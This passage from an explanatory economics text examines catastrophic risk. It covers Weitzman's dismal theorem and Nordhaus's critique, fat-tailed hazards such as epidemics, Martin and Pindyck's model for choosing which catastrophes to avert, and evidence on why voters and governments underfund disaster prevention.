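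Weitzman thought climate change fitted the model better than other hazards. Averaging 22 studies gave about a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. After adding feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, he put the chance of warming above 10°C at 5% and above 20°C at 1%, and called these figures "wildly uncertain". Asteroids worried him less, because astronomers know much more about how often they strike.

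### The exchange with Nordhaus

William Nordhaus, whose climate models Weitzman was criticising, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) illustrates the argument with an asteroid that has a tiny chance of destroying all consumption and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If marginal utility is unbounded, as in Weitzman's model, society should pay even if the chance is 1 in 10^1,000,000, but real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

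Nordhaus also argued that a fat tail alone doesn't make expected marginal utility infinite. If the chance of consumption falling below a level c shrinks in proportion to c^p, expected marginal utility is infinite only if η is at least p. To estimate p, Nordhaus collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was about 4.2 for all falls above 15% and about 2.4 for falls above 70%. The most extreme falls all came from Liberia.

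Taking 3 as a typical exponent, Nordhaus concluded that η would have to be at least 4, higher than economists normally observe. That threshold is too high by one, because his exponents describe the chance of falling below a given level. An η of 3 would be enough, or about 2.3 with the fattest tails in his data, which is close to Weitzman's 2. The data also can't settle the question, because no country fell anywhere near the levels on which the theorem depends, and a collapsing country, unlike a collapsing world, can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid.

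A further objection is that the theorem doesn't imply any particular policy. An infinite value for the first unit saved doesn't mean that society should save everything. If people could store consumption with certainty, the store would guarantee a minimum level of future consumption, and Larry Karp showed that they would never store more than half. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, answers that nobody can make such a guaranteed transfer when the climate is uncertain. The right policy depends on how much cutting emissions thins the tail. In one version of the standard model, if η exceeds 1.5 and the cuts don't thin the tail at all, the expected loss is infinite at every level of spending.

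In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) defended the idea more than the mathematics. He agreed that nobody would pay everything to avoid a catastrophe, but argued that removing the infinity leaves a large number whose size depends on how the modeller cuts off the tail. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own models.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about whether governments could wait and change course if warming turned out to be severe. Weitzman doubted it, because about 35% of any added carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century and 20% after a thousand years. Later models are more favourable to Nordhaus. Conte and Kelly describe one in which a few decades of temperature data thin the tail considerably, and governments still have time to change course. They would have much less time in a pandemic or a nuclear war.

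Nordhaus was right that Weitzman's infinite result depends on an unrealistic assumption about near-zero consumption. Weitzman's point about cut-offs still holds, but its importance depends on how much the answer changes across reasonable cut-offs.

### Putting a limit on the loss

Weitzman set a limit using the value of a statistical life (VSL). He let λ stand for the value of avoiding ruin, as a multiple of consumption per person. λ is roughly 100 for an individual life, but he thought it should be much higher for civilisation as a whole and used 1,000 as an example. With η at 2, these values imply that life ends when consumption falls to about 1% or 0.1% of today's level, respectively.

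If q is the probability of ruin, the same utility function gives the share of consumption that people would pay to remove the risk entirely:

q × λ ÷ (1 + q × λ)

In Weitzman's example, the chance of ruin is 0.5% and λ, the value placed on civilisation, is 1,000, which gives 83% of consumption. At the same probability, the result is 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000, so it depends heavily on λ, as Weitzman said it would.

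At very small probabilities the formula becomes q × λ, an ordinary expected loss. For a risk of 1 in a million and a λ of 1,000, people would pay about 0.1% of their consumption. For a risk of 1 in 10^20 they would pay practically nothing, so Nordhaus's asteroid no longer dominates the calculation. With any finite λ, the amount people would pay falls toward zero as the probability does.

Other economists have directly limited how extreme the outcomes in their climate models can be. Costello and colleagues capped warming at levels from 20°C to 50°C and found that people would pay 3% to 5% of consumption to eliminate all damage, whichever cap they used. But they assumed that 11°C of warming would reduce output by only 20%, which Weitzman would have thought far too low. Newbold and Daigneault instead set a minimum level of consumption. They found that people would pay 10% of consumption a year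 if the minimum was 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it was a ten-millionth of today's level.

The lower floor isn't credible, since people would starve long before they reached it. The higher floor is also below subsistence, but Conte and Kelly compare the 10% it implies people would pay with the cost of eliminating carbon emissions, which is about 7.4% of world output in Nordhaus's own model. If people would pay more than 7.4%, the policy conclusion is zero emissions, whether or not the calculation produces an infinite value.

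Millner prefers a utility function that stays finite even at zero consumption, with a parameter, ν, that controls how bad zero consumption is. The value of a guaranteed future unit of consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1 but changes little above 1, so Millner suggests values in that higher range. However, at Millner's η of 4 and a ν of 1, losing all consumption is only about 1.6 times as bad as losing one period's consumption valued at today's marginal utility, compared with around 100 times in studies of the value of a statistical life. The function avoids extreme results because it makes ruin fairly mild, so an analyst who uses it still has to add a separate cost for deaths.

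Millner also shows that bounded utility for each person doesn't guarantee a bounded loss for society. If people differ in their aversion to risk, a very small group of extremely cautious people can dominate the total loss. Surveys are a poor guide to that total because a sample of ordinary size will probably miss this group.

### Which hazards have fat tails

One test for a fat tail is to choose a threshold and measure the average amount by which losses above it exceed it. In a fat-tailed distribution, this average grows as the threshold rises, so new records tend to beat old ones by a wide margin. New sprinting records tend to beat old ones only narrowly, which suggests a thin tail.

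Conte and Kelly find that hurricane damage is fat-tailed but hurricane intensity is not. Hurricane Patricia in 2015 set the intensity record, measured by lowest central pressure, but beat the previous record by only about 1%. In contrast, the bell curve that best fits the damage from US hurricanes implies that 1% of storms should cause more than $31.1 billion in damage, but 3 of 71 (about 4%) did. The likely reason is that city sizes are fat-tailed, with an exponent of about 1, so a storm of ordinary strength can do extraordinary damage if it hits a large city. Conte and Kelly also list river floods, volcanic eruptions, landslides, wildfires and the sizes of near-Earth asteroids as fat-tailed.

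Epidemics appear to have the fattest tails of all. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of the deaths on the list.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, explains how this can happen even if growth rates vary only moderately. Infections growing 5% a day multiply about 130-fold in 100 days, while those growing 10% a day multiply almost 14,000-fold. A thin-tailed distribution of growth rates can therefore produce a fat-tailed distribution of deaths.

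| Hazard | Data | Tail exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epidemic deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | 72 epidemics, fitted above 200,000 deaths | about 0.6 |
| Epidemic deaths (Corral) | the same list, fitted above 33,000 deaths | 0.34 |
| US hurricane damage (Conte and Kelly) | storms up to 2017 | 2 or less |
| Falls in national output (Nordhaus) | 188 countries, 1950–2007 | 4.2 overall, 2.4 for falls above 70% |

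With an exponent below 1, the average would be infinite if deaths had no cap, but an epidemic can't kill more people than there are. Using a world population of 7.7 billion as the cap, Cirillo and Taleb raise the average from 4.9 million deaths to 7 million. However, the margin of error for their estimate of the exponent includes values above 1.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the list and found that a log-normal distribution fits it equally well. Simulated log-normal data also passed the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a fat tail. The list, drawn mostly from Wikipedia, is clearly incomplete. The Black Death is the only epidemic it contains between 735 and 1485.

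Corral's log-normal distribution has a finite average even without a cap, but that average is about 26 million deaths per epidemic. With a cap at the world population, it is still about 14 million, twice Cirillo and Taleb's figure. The two curves fit the same 72 epidemics but differ in the probabilities they give to events larger than any of them, so the type of distribution matters less than how it extends beyond the data.

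### What an analyst should do differently

The most useful check is to repeat the calculation with different cut-offs and see whether the decision changes. Nordhaus gives the example of a building code for an earthquake zone. Planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years might mean keeping buildings 100 metres from the fault. If planning for the worst in 1,000 or 10,000 years gives nearly the same distance, the tail doesn't matter much. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the tail determines the answer, and the analyst should tell policymakers so instead of presenting a single figure.

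Even then, the decision is clear if a measure is worth its cost under every defensible cap, exponent and value of λ, because no one has to choose among them. Break-even analysis relies on similar reasoning. The analyst should still give a reason for each cap. World population is a good cap for deaths, but the largest loss on record is a bad cap because, under a fat tail, the next record may be far higher.

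Counting the disasters a measure prevents can also be very misleading. In the example with an exponent of 0.5 and a cap of 1 million, a measure that stopped every loss below 100 would prevent 90% of losses but lower the average loss only from 1,999 to 1,990. A measure that raised the exponent to 0.6 would cut the average by more than two-thirds, to about 630, although most years would look much the same. For epidemics, this reasoning favours stopping outbreaks before they spread widely and preventing gatherings where one person infects many others.

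Not every project needs these precautions. Weitzman noted that most cost-benefit analyses concern losses that are small compared with society's total wealth, and ordinary averages work well enough for them.

Fat tails also affect Shulman and Thornley's main calculation, which counts only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. With an exponent of 0.6 and deaths capped at the world population, about half of expected deaths from epidemics would come from those that kill fewer than 5 billion. If their pandemic measures reduced the risk of epidemics of every size by the same proportion, the calculation would miss about half the lives those measures save.

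## Choosing among several catastrophes

Posner assessed asteroids, bioterrorism and the collider one at a time, on the principle that a precaution should go ahead if it is worth more than it costs. Martin and Pindyck show that this rule can fail when a society faces several catastrophes that are expensive to prevent. Even if each precaution is worth its cost on its own, the best policy may be to take only some of them.

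Large prevention projects reduce consumption, and each sacrifice makes the next one more painful. A household that has already given up a fifth of its income will miss the next $1,000 more than it missed the first.

### The model

In Martin and Pindyck's model, catastrophes strike at random and independently of each other, and each one permanently cuts everyone's consumption by some share. The benefit of eliminating a hazard, w, is the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to do so. The cost, t, is the share they would actually have to give up. As in Weitzman's model, η measures aversion to risk. Martin and Pindyck assume that it is above 1, and cite estimates of 2 to 5.

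They convert both numbers into proportional changes in utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − t)^(1−η) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score, where the score is:

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Doing nothing scores 1. The costs multiply because each project takes a share of what is left after the others are paid for. Because the hazards are independent, each enters the welfare formula as a separate term, and eliminating a hazard removes its term, so the benefits add.

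Suppose there are five identical catastrophes, with w at 10%, t at 6% and η at 3. B is then about 0.235 and K about 0.132. The last column below shows the permanent rise in consumption that would make people better off by the same amount.

| Catastrophes averted | Score | Equivalent rise in consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.091 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 1.147 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.175 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 1.182 | 8.7% |
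| 5 | 1.170 | 8.2% |

The society should avert four of the five catastrophes. Once it has, averting the fifth is worth only 5.6% of the remaining consumption but still costs 6%. Comparing only the total benefit with the total cost would wrongly favor averting all five, because people would pay about 32% of consumption to do so and the total cost is about 27%. The levees had the same problem, but their second stage did less than the first to prevent the flood, whereas the fifth measure here works just as well as the first.

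### Why the values depend on each other

Martin and Pindyck give a simpler example with two catastrophes that are certain to strike at a future date, each of which would halve consumption. If η is 2, people who faced only one catastrophe would give up 33% of their consumption to avert it. If they also faced the other and nobody could stop it, they would give up 40% to avert the first.

The second catastrophe has two opposite effects on the value of averting the first. It leaves people with less to lose, but it also makes them poorer, so each unit they lose matters more. The second effect is stronger when η is above 1, and the first is stronger when η is below 1. At exactly 1 the two cancel out, and the ordinary rule works for projects of any size. In a 2014 version of the paper, Martin and Pindyck set η to 0, so that a unit of consumption is worth the same to rich and poor. People would then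 pay 30% to avert a 60% loss, but only 20% if another catastrophe was also going to halve their consumption.

People would pay 60% to avert both catastrophes in the first example, less than twice the 40% they would pay to avert one. Averting one removes the background risk that made the other more valuable to avert, and paying for it leaves less to spend. If each costs 35% to avert, averting just one is best, although averting both is still better than averting neither.

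In general, a further project is worth adding only if

B ÷ K > 1 + the sum of the Bs already secured

Suppose η is 3, and a society already spends 20% to avert one catastrophe, though it would have paid 60%. A second project costs 10% and would be worth 20% on its own, but after the first project it is worth only 4.3% of what remains, less than half its cost.

Averting the worst catastrophe first and then checking whether the next is still worthwhile can also go wrong. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, with η at 2, averting one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Averting either of two others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. The first is the best single choice, with a score of 1.33. Adding one of the others raises the score to 1.39, but adding the third lowers it to 1.37, so a government using this method would stop at two. It could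 have scored 1.41 by averting only the two cheaper catastrophes. The only method that always works is to score every combination, and there are 128 combinations for seven hazards and more than a million for twenty.

### When the projects are small

The ordinary rule applies again when the projects take up only a small share of the economy. If the five identical catastrophes were a tenth as large, with w at 1% and t at 0.6%, the society should avert all five. If it faced more catastrophes of the same kind, it should avert as many as 34.

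But 34 such projects would together cost about 18% of consumption, close to the 22% that the four large ones cost. Many small projects can therefore make people poor enough for the ordinary rule to fail.

For the same reason, many small hazards can crowd out a large one. Suppose η is 4 and there are dozens of small hazards. Averting each one costs 0.5% of consumption and is worth 1%. If a large catastrophe costs 5% to avert, the ordinary rule is to avert it if doing so is worth more than 5%. With the small hazards present, averting it has to be worth about 8.7%, or about 15% if the small ones cost only 0.25% each to avert.

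At the 8.7% threshold, paying for the large project means giving up about ten of the small ones, which together cost about the same and are worth twice their cost. The large project is therefore worth choosing only if its benefits are comparably high relative to its cost.

### Seven real catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the model to seven hazards, using a 2% rate of time preference and 2% economic growth. The percentage in each of the last two columns is what averting the hazard is worth, given that the other six exist.

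| Hazard | Expected events per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Worth, and verdict, if η = 2 | Worth, and verdict, if η = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | about 17% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, leave | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, leave |
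| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, leave |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, leave | 2.0%, leave |

All seven pass the ordinary test at both values of η, but in the model two fail at the lower value and three at the higher. The result for climate changes because that catastrophe is rare but severe, and a higher η gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

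Martin and Pindyck call their model's inputs "speculative and largely illustrative". They knew of no estimate of the cost of preventing a mega-virus, so they assumed 2% of consumption. For nuclear terrorism, they roughly averaged one author's estimate of a 50% chance in ten years with others' estimates of about 5%, and they used the same rate for bioterrorism. The frequencies of natural disasters rest on much better data, from 196 countries. But the study they drew on found a statistically significant effect on output ten years later only for the very largest disasters, while the model assumes that the average flood permanently lowers consumption by 1%.

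The choice of which catastrophes to avert can also depend on differences in value too small for anyone to estimate. With η at 4, storms would be added to the list if averting them were worth 8.4% of consumption instead of 8.2%.

On the other hand, getting the list slightly wrong does little harm, and averting too many catastrophes is far less harmful than averting none. By the model's formula, a society that followed the ordinary rule and averted all seven would be worse off than with the best set by about 1% of consumption if η is 2, or 2% if η is 4. Averting none would leave it worse off by 22% or 34%, respectively.

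### Counting deaths

A mega-virus mostly kills people and may leave the survivors about as rich as before. The seven-hazard exercise converts deaths into lost consumption by multiplying the share of people killed by five. Martin and Pindyck (2020) model deaths directly in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. They set the value of a statistical life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption, in the middle of a range of estimates from three to ten. A pandemic that kills 5% of the population is then as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption if η is 2, or a 21% fall if η is 4.

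They study pandemics alongside economic slumps, with η set at 3. In the lower-risk case, a pandemic comes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people, and a slump comes every 13 years and cuts consumption by 12%. People would pay about 10% of consumption to end pandemics and 23% to end slumps. About 40% of the amount they would pay to end pandemics is due to the background risk of slumps. In the higher-risk case, pandemics are twice as frequent, and slumps are smaller but much more frequent. People would then pay 18% to end pandemics and 31% to end slumps.

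The value of averting several catastrophes together still differs from the sum of the values of averting each one alone. But the simple score no longer works, because deaths divide the population into two groups that the model has to treat differently. A government would have to calculate welfare separately for each combination of policies.

These large values depend heavily on the VSL. If the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the country's output over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck concede that adding up individual values this way overstates what society would pay. But even with a VSL of two or three times lifetime consumption, ending pandemics would be worth 4% to 9% of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The budget of the US Centers for Disease Control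 and Prevention that year was about $8 billion.

That gap strongly suggests that spending is too low, although, like Posner's inverse method, it compares totals rather than margins.

### How much this matters for real budgets

The advice to leave some catastrophes alone depends partly on how costs rise as a risk is reduced further. Martin and Pindyck also let governments choose how far to reduce each risk. If each further reduction takes the same share of the remaining consumption, governments should normally reduce at most one risk partially, and either eliminate each of the others or leave it alone. But if the first reductions are almost free and the last ones prohibitively expensive, governments should spend something on every hazard, though less than if it were the only one. The second case seems more realistic for most hazards. For example, inspecting some shipping containers is cheap,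 but making nuclear terrorism impossible may not be feasible at any price.

The result also depends on treating costs and benefits as changes in the level of consumption. If both changed its growth rate instead, the ordinary rule would hold even for large projects. Martin and Pindyck consider that a much less reasonable way to model costs.

Tsur and Zemel, in *Coping with Multiple Catastrophic Threats*, extend the framework to hazards whose probability depends on policy and precautions that build up gradually. Governments then have to decide which threats to act on and how fast to act on each.

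Some measures reduce several risks at once, which can make it worthwhile to avert a catastrophe that wouldn't be worth averting on its own. With η at 4, for example, bioterrorism isn't worth averting for 3% of consumption, but averting it would add no cost if the programme that stops nuclear terrorism also stopped bioterrorism. The seven-hazard table probably counts some costs twice, since both terrorism estimates include surveillance and intelligence, and both the virus and bioterrorism estimates include the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

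Local emergency planners deal with the same kind of overlap. *Optimizing Resource Allocation to Mitigate the Risk of Disruptive Events* (2025) considers 52 projects and 16 hazards in Iowa. Four of the projects reduce all 16 hazards, and the analysis assumes that they are half as effective as more targeted ones. If the hazards were equally serious, such a project would still achieve eight times as much as one that works against a single hazard. The value of general-purpose measures depends, however, on the assumed 50% effectiveness.

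Finally, actual budgets may be too small for funding one project to matter much to the case for another. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, or 0.3% of what Americans consume, and on their cautious assumptions it is worth about 0.5%. With η at 3, adopting it would raise the benefit required of the next small project from 1 to about 1.01 times that project's cost. Even on their central assumptions, where the package is worth 20 times its cost, the requirement would rise only to about 1.13 times. So at present levels of spending, one prevention programme is rarely a good reason to reject another that is clearly worth more than it costs.

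## Why voters and governments neglect prevention

Governments often fail to fund prevention programmes that are clearly worth more than they cost. This may be partly because of how people treat small risks to their own money, and partly because politicians gain little by acting early.

### How people insure against rare losses

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss and varied the chance of the loss from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The same split appeared when the loss was $40, and it persisted through fifty rounds.

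The average of such bids can match the expected loss even when no individual bid does. If the expected loss is 40 cents, and half the bidders offer nothing for insurance while the other half offer 80 cents, the average bid is exactly 40 cents. Bidders also learn less from fifty rounds than one might expect, because with a 1% chance of loss in each round, about 60% of fifty-round runs contain no loss.

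Outside the laboratory, most people seem to ignore the risk. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, cite figures showing that only 20% to 27% of households in high-risk US flood areas had flood insurance between 1992 and 1997. Justin Gallagher (2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies rises by about 9% after a large flood, then falls back to its old level over roughly nine years. The increase was about a third as large in communities that stayed dry but watched the same local television stations. A flood usually changes the odds of the next one very little, so people seem to buy insurance because they remember the flood and drop it as they forget.

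Ignoring a rare risk can be reasonable. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) suggests that people weigh costs and benefits correctly but must spend time or money to learn the odds. Suppose a homeowner has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $100,000. The expected loss is $100, and a cautious owner might value full cover at $150. If the annual premium is $120, buying it leaves the owner $30 better off, which may not be worth an afternoon of research. The explanation is less convincing for someone who would renew the policy for ten years, because one afternoon of research would then bring a $30 gain every year.

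If the obstacle is that information is hard to get, telling people the odds should help. In a later web experiment, *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly told participants the probability of a hurricane and the loss it would cause. About 63% behaved consistently with expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, but more than a third did not, even though they knew the odds.

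The time frame used to state the odds may also matter. A 1% yearly chance of a flood is a 26% chance of at least one flood over thirty years, and Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, note that showing people the longer-run figure could increase purchases of flood insurance. They treat whether the effect lasts as an open question.

### What politicians gain from prevention

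Another problem for politicians who fund prevention is that voters can't see when it succeeds. Voters can see relief cheques after a flood, but when a levee holds they have to imagine the flood that didn't happen, and if no storm comes they have no result to judge. Journalists also have more reason to cover a rescue than a drainage project.

Short terms of office make this worse. Healy and Malhotra assume a 4% interest rate and 6% yearly depreciation for US disaster projects. At those rates, only about a third of a project's benefit arrives in the first four-year term after the money is spent, and someone else will probably be in office when the rest arrives.

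Budget rules also discourage prevention. When the US Congress considers a levee, its budget office counts the cost but generally not the later savings on disaster relief, because a future Congress will decide how much relief to pay. A levee that costs $100 million and would probably save $300 million in relief therefore appears as $100 million of spending. Congress usually passes relief as emergency spending, outside the normal limits. In 2018 it partly corrected for this bias by letting the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) set aside money for prevention from the fund that pays for relief. But the amount depends on what FEMA spends on major disasters, so the prevention budget grows after those disasters happen.

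The people whom prevention would save are also hard to organise, because nobody knows which families a levee will save in 2050. Farmers who have lost a crop know who they are and have associations that can lobby for them. Healy and Malhotra find some evidence of this difference in the spending data. A county that gave the president's party one more percentage point of the vote received about 1.8% more relief at the next opportunity, but no more preparedness money. They also cite research that attributes nearly half of FEMA's relief payments to politics rather than need.

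### The Samaritan's dilemma

Expecting disaster relief can weaken the case for local precautions. The economist James Buchanan described the general problem in 1975 and called it the Samaritan's dilemma. A Samaritan would rather help someone in trouble than not, whatever that person did beforehand, and the person takes less care because they know this.

Suppose a levee costs a town $10 million and prevents $20 million of expected damage. A town that bears all its own losses would build the levee. If the national government pays for 59% of any damage, the levee saves the town only $8.2 million, so the town is better off without it, even though the country is worse off.

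In Healy and Malhotra's data, federal relief equaled 11 cents per dollar of disaster damage in the three years before the 1988 election and 59 cents before the 2004 election. If relief goes to the same people who would have paid for precautions, a town had to prevent about $1.10 of damage for each dollar it spent on a local project to break even in the first period, and about $2.40 in the second.

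A government could threaten to withhold relief from towns that took no precautions, but few would believe it, because helping after a flood is kinder and more popular than refusing. The government can more credibly pay part of the cost of a levee in advance, or make building codes or insurance a condition of aid. Like towns that expect relief, industries that expect a bailout have less reason to take precautions.

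The dilemma should be weaker for hazards that mostly kill people, because relief can't compensate the dead. It disappears for a catastrophe so large that nobody is left to send help, so it can't explain the neglect of extinction risks.

### Risks that nobody has experienced

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) explains the neglect of rare catastrophes by contrasting them with tragedies of the commons, such as overfishing, in which each user gains by taking more than their share and everyone suffers. Damage to a commons is visible and recurs, so societies can learn from it and agree on rules. Wiener's "uncommons" risks are so rare, and potentially so large, that societies have no chance to learn from experience and agree on rules in this way.

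Voters and governments neglect prevention partly for psychological reasons. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, and they have none to recall for these risks. Their concern also does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Another reason is legal, since the threat of a lawsuit deters nobody if the disaster would destroy the person responsible or the courts.

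Wiener suggests that experts worry more than the public about the rarest hazards, although the public often worries more about familiar ones. The flood data fit his account of familiar hazards, since people buy insurance after a flood and later forget about it. But those data can't show whether he is right about the rarest catastrophes, which experts haven't experienced either.

Wiener concludes that the best reason to act early is the inability to learn from mistakes, more than uncertainty itself. But he doesn't endorse every precaution, because a precaution can create a catastrophic risk of its own. In 1994, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro similarly warned that a system able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

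### Healy and Malhotra's study of US counties

Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters give politicians the wrong incentives. For the 3,141 US counties, they combined results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending by programme and of damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and other natural events. They classed spending after a disaster as relief, which was mostly payments to people such as farmers who had lost crops. Preparedness covered earlier spending on things like flood control, fire training and plans for earthquakes.

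| Three years before the election of | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relief per person | $5.00 | $7.20 | $37.42 | $34.50 | $68.18 |
| Preparedness per person | $1.41 | $1.00 | $1.11 | $1.59 | $0.53 |
| Preparedness per $1 of relief | $0.28 | $0.14 | $0.03 | $0.05 | $0.01 |

The last column leaves out grants to fire departments after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Those grants were mainly about terrorism, and including them raises the final figure to 5 cents.

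The main calculation was a regression of this form:

incumbent party's vote = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, so the estimates depend on how each county changed from one election to the next. The year effect removes national swings. Damage, relief and preparedness are each measured as the logarithm of one plus the dollars per person, because a few counties received very large sums.

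Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. A county whose relief rose from $1 to $10 per person gave the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. The coefficient for preparedness was −0.14, with a standard error of 0.10, compared with 0.45 for relief. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval for preparedness is less than a sixth of the relief coefficient, so the finding isn't just due to noisy data.

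Looking for an explanation, Healy and Malhotra found that only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, not money for things like clearing debris. That suggests voters prefer private benefits to public goods. They couldn't tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went to individuals, because only 0.4% of it did. Spending in the year before the election had about the same effect as spending over three years, which is evidence against the idea that voters simply forget earlier spending.

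They also found no reward for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and took this as evidence that the lack of reward wasn't due to voters crediting the wrong president. That test is less convincing, because a levee finished before the election has usually not yet stopped a flood.

### What a dollar of preparedness saved

The same records gave an estimate of what voters were passing up. Counties that had received 1% more preparedness money over the previous two election cycles suffered about 0.105% less damage in the next one. In national totals:

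0.105% of $47 billion in damage = $49.4 million

1% of preparedness spending = $6.7 million

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37

Each dollar therefore saved about $7 in one four-year cycle. The saving rose to about $15 when later cycles were included, with allowance for interest and wear. Adding $1 per American to the preparedness budget, or $291 million in all, would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion.

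The standard $15 figure is much less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.105 estimate is about 0.02 to 0.19, which implies a full return of $3 to $27. The conversion into dollars also probably overstates the return, because it applies the 0.105% reduction to damage in every county. Only 35% of the county records show any preparedness spending in a given cycle, and a 1% increase adds nothing where spending was zero. Healy and Malhotra add that governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first, so the next project would save less than the average one.

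The 0.105 is also an estimate of how much each extra 1% of spending reduces the loss, which Parson's budget rule requires and Posner's method left out. If that effect stayed the same as the budget grew, and each dollar saved $15, the best budget would be about twelve times the actual one, or around $2.3 billion a year instead of $195 million. That is still less than the $3.05 billion a year the government spent on relief. If each dollar saved $4, it would be three to four times the actual budget. No one has data on budgets that large, but even the $4 return, the bottom of the range, supports spending more.

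### Whether voters really prefer relief

Malhotra later used the 2009 result in Good Authority to explain why the United States was so poorly equipped for a pandemic. But election results reflect how voters act on the information they have, and few voters know what their county spent on flood control.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In the first survey, 69% chose prevention over relief as the government's priority, and 20% chose relief. Most Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Before respondents were told the difference between the two, 30% mentioned prevention in their own words, about as many as mentioned relief.

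They also described imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, some had done so to pay for relief, and some had held spending down. Governors who raised prevention spending gained 3.3 times as much extra support as those who raised relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

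Survey respondents often say they favour sensible policies, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. They found 11 referendums from 1990 to 2022 that dealt only with disaster preparedness and that state legislatures had put on general-election ballots. Voters passed nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on those ballots. One more defeat would have put the rate below that average. Legislators also choose when to hold these votes, often after a disaster. California's flood-control bond of 2006 won 64% of the vote a year after Hurricane Katrina, although experts had been calling the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" since before the storm.

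Older surveys support the same conclusion. Gilens and colleagues note that when Bechtel and Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief, the median person gave 48% to preparation. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that people who had just learned what their state spent on preparedness and relief wanted it to spend about six times as much on both. Such answers call for caution, because people who want increases that large may not be thinking hard about cost.

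The two sets of results are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. The survey fully described what its governors had done, while a real president's drainage projects rarely make even the local news. Politicians may also misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically believe voters care more about relief than prevention. Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the survey, has said that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention (Georgia Tech, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, 2026).

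Voters may reward prevention more when it is publicised. In the late 1990s, a FEMA programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked openly with local businesses and leaders. Relative to 1996, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in 2000 there than in other counties. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because FEMA hadn't picked the communities at random. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, and the programme was later credited with limiting the damage.

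Public attention to prevention also fades after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as the top concern. The questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain a drop of that size.

### Voters who can't tell prevention from waste

Better information about the benefits of prevention might not be enough to correct underinvestment. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a model in which fully rational voters know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates. The problem arises because only the politicians know their own motives.

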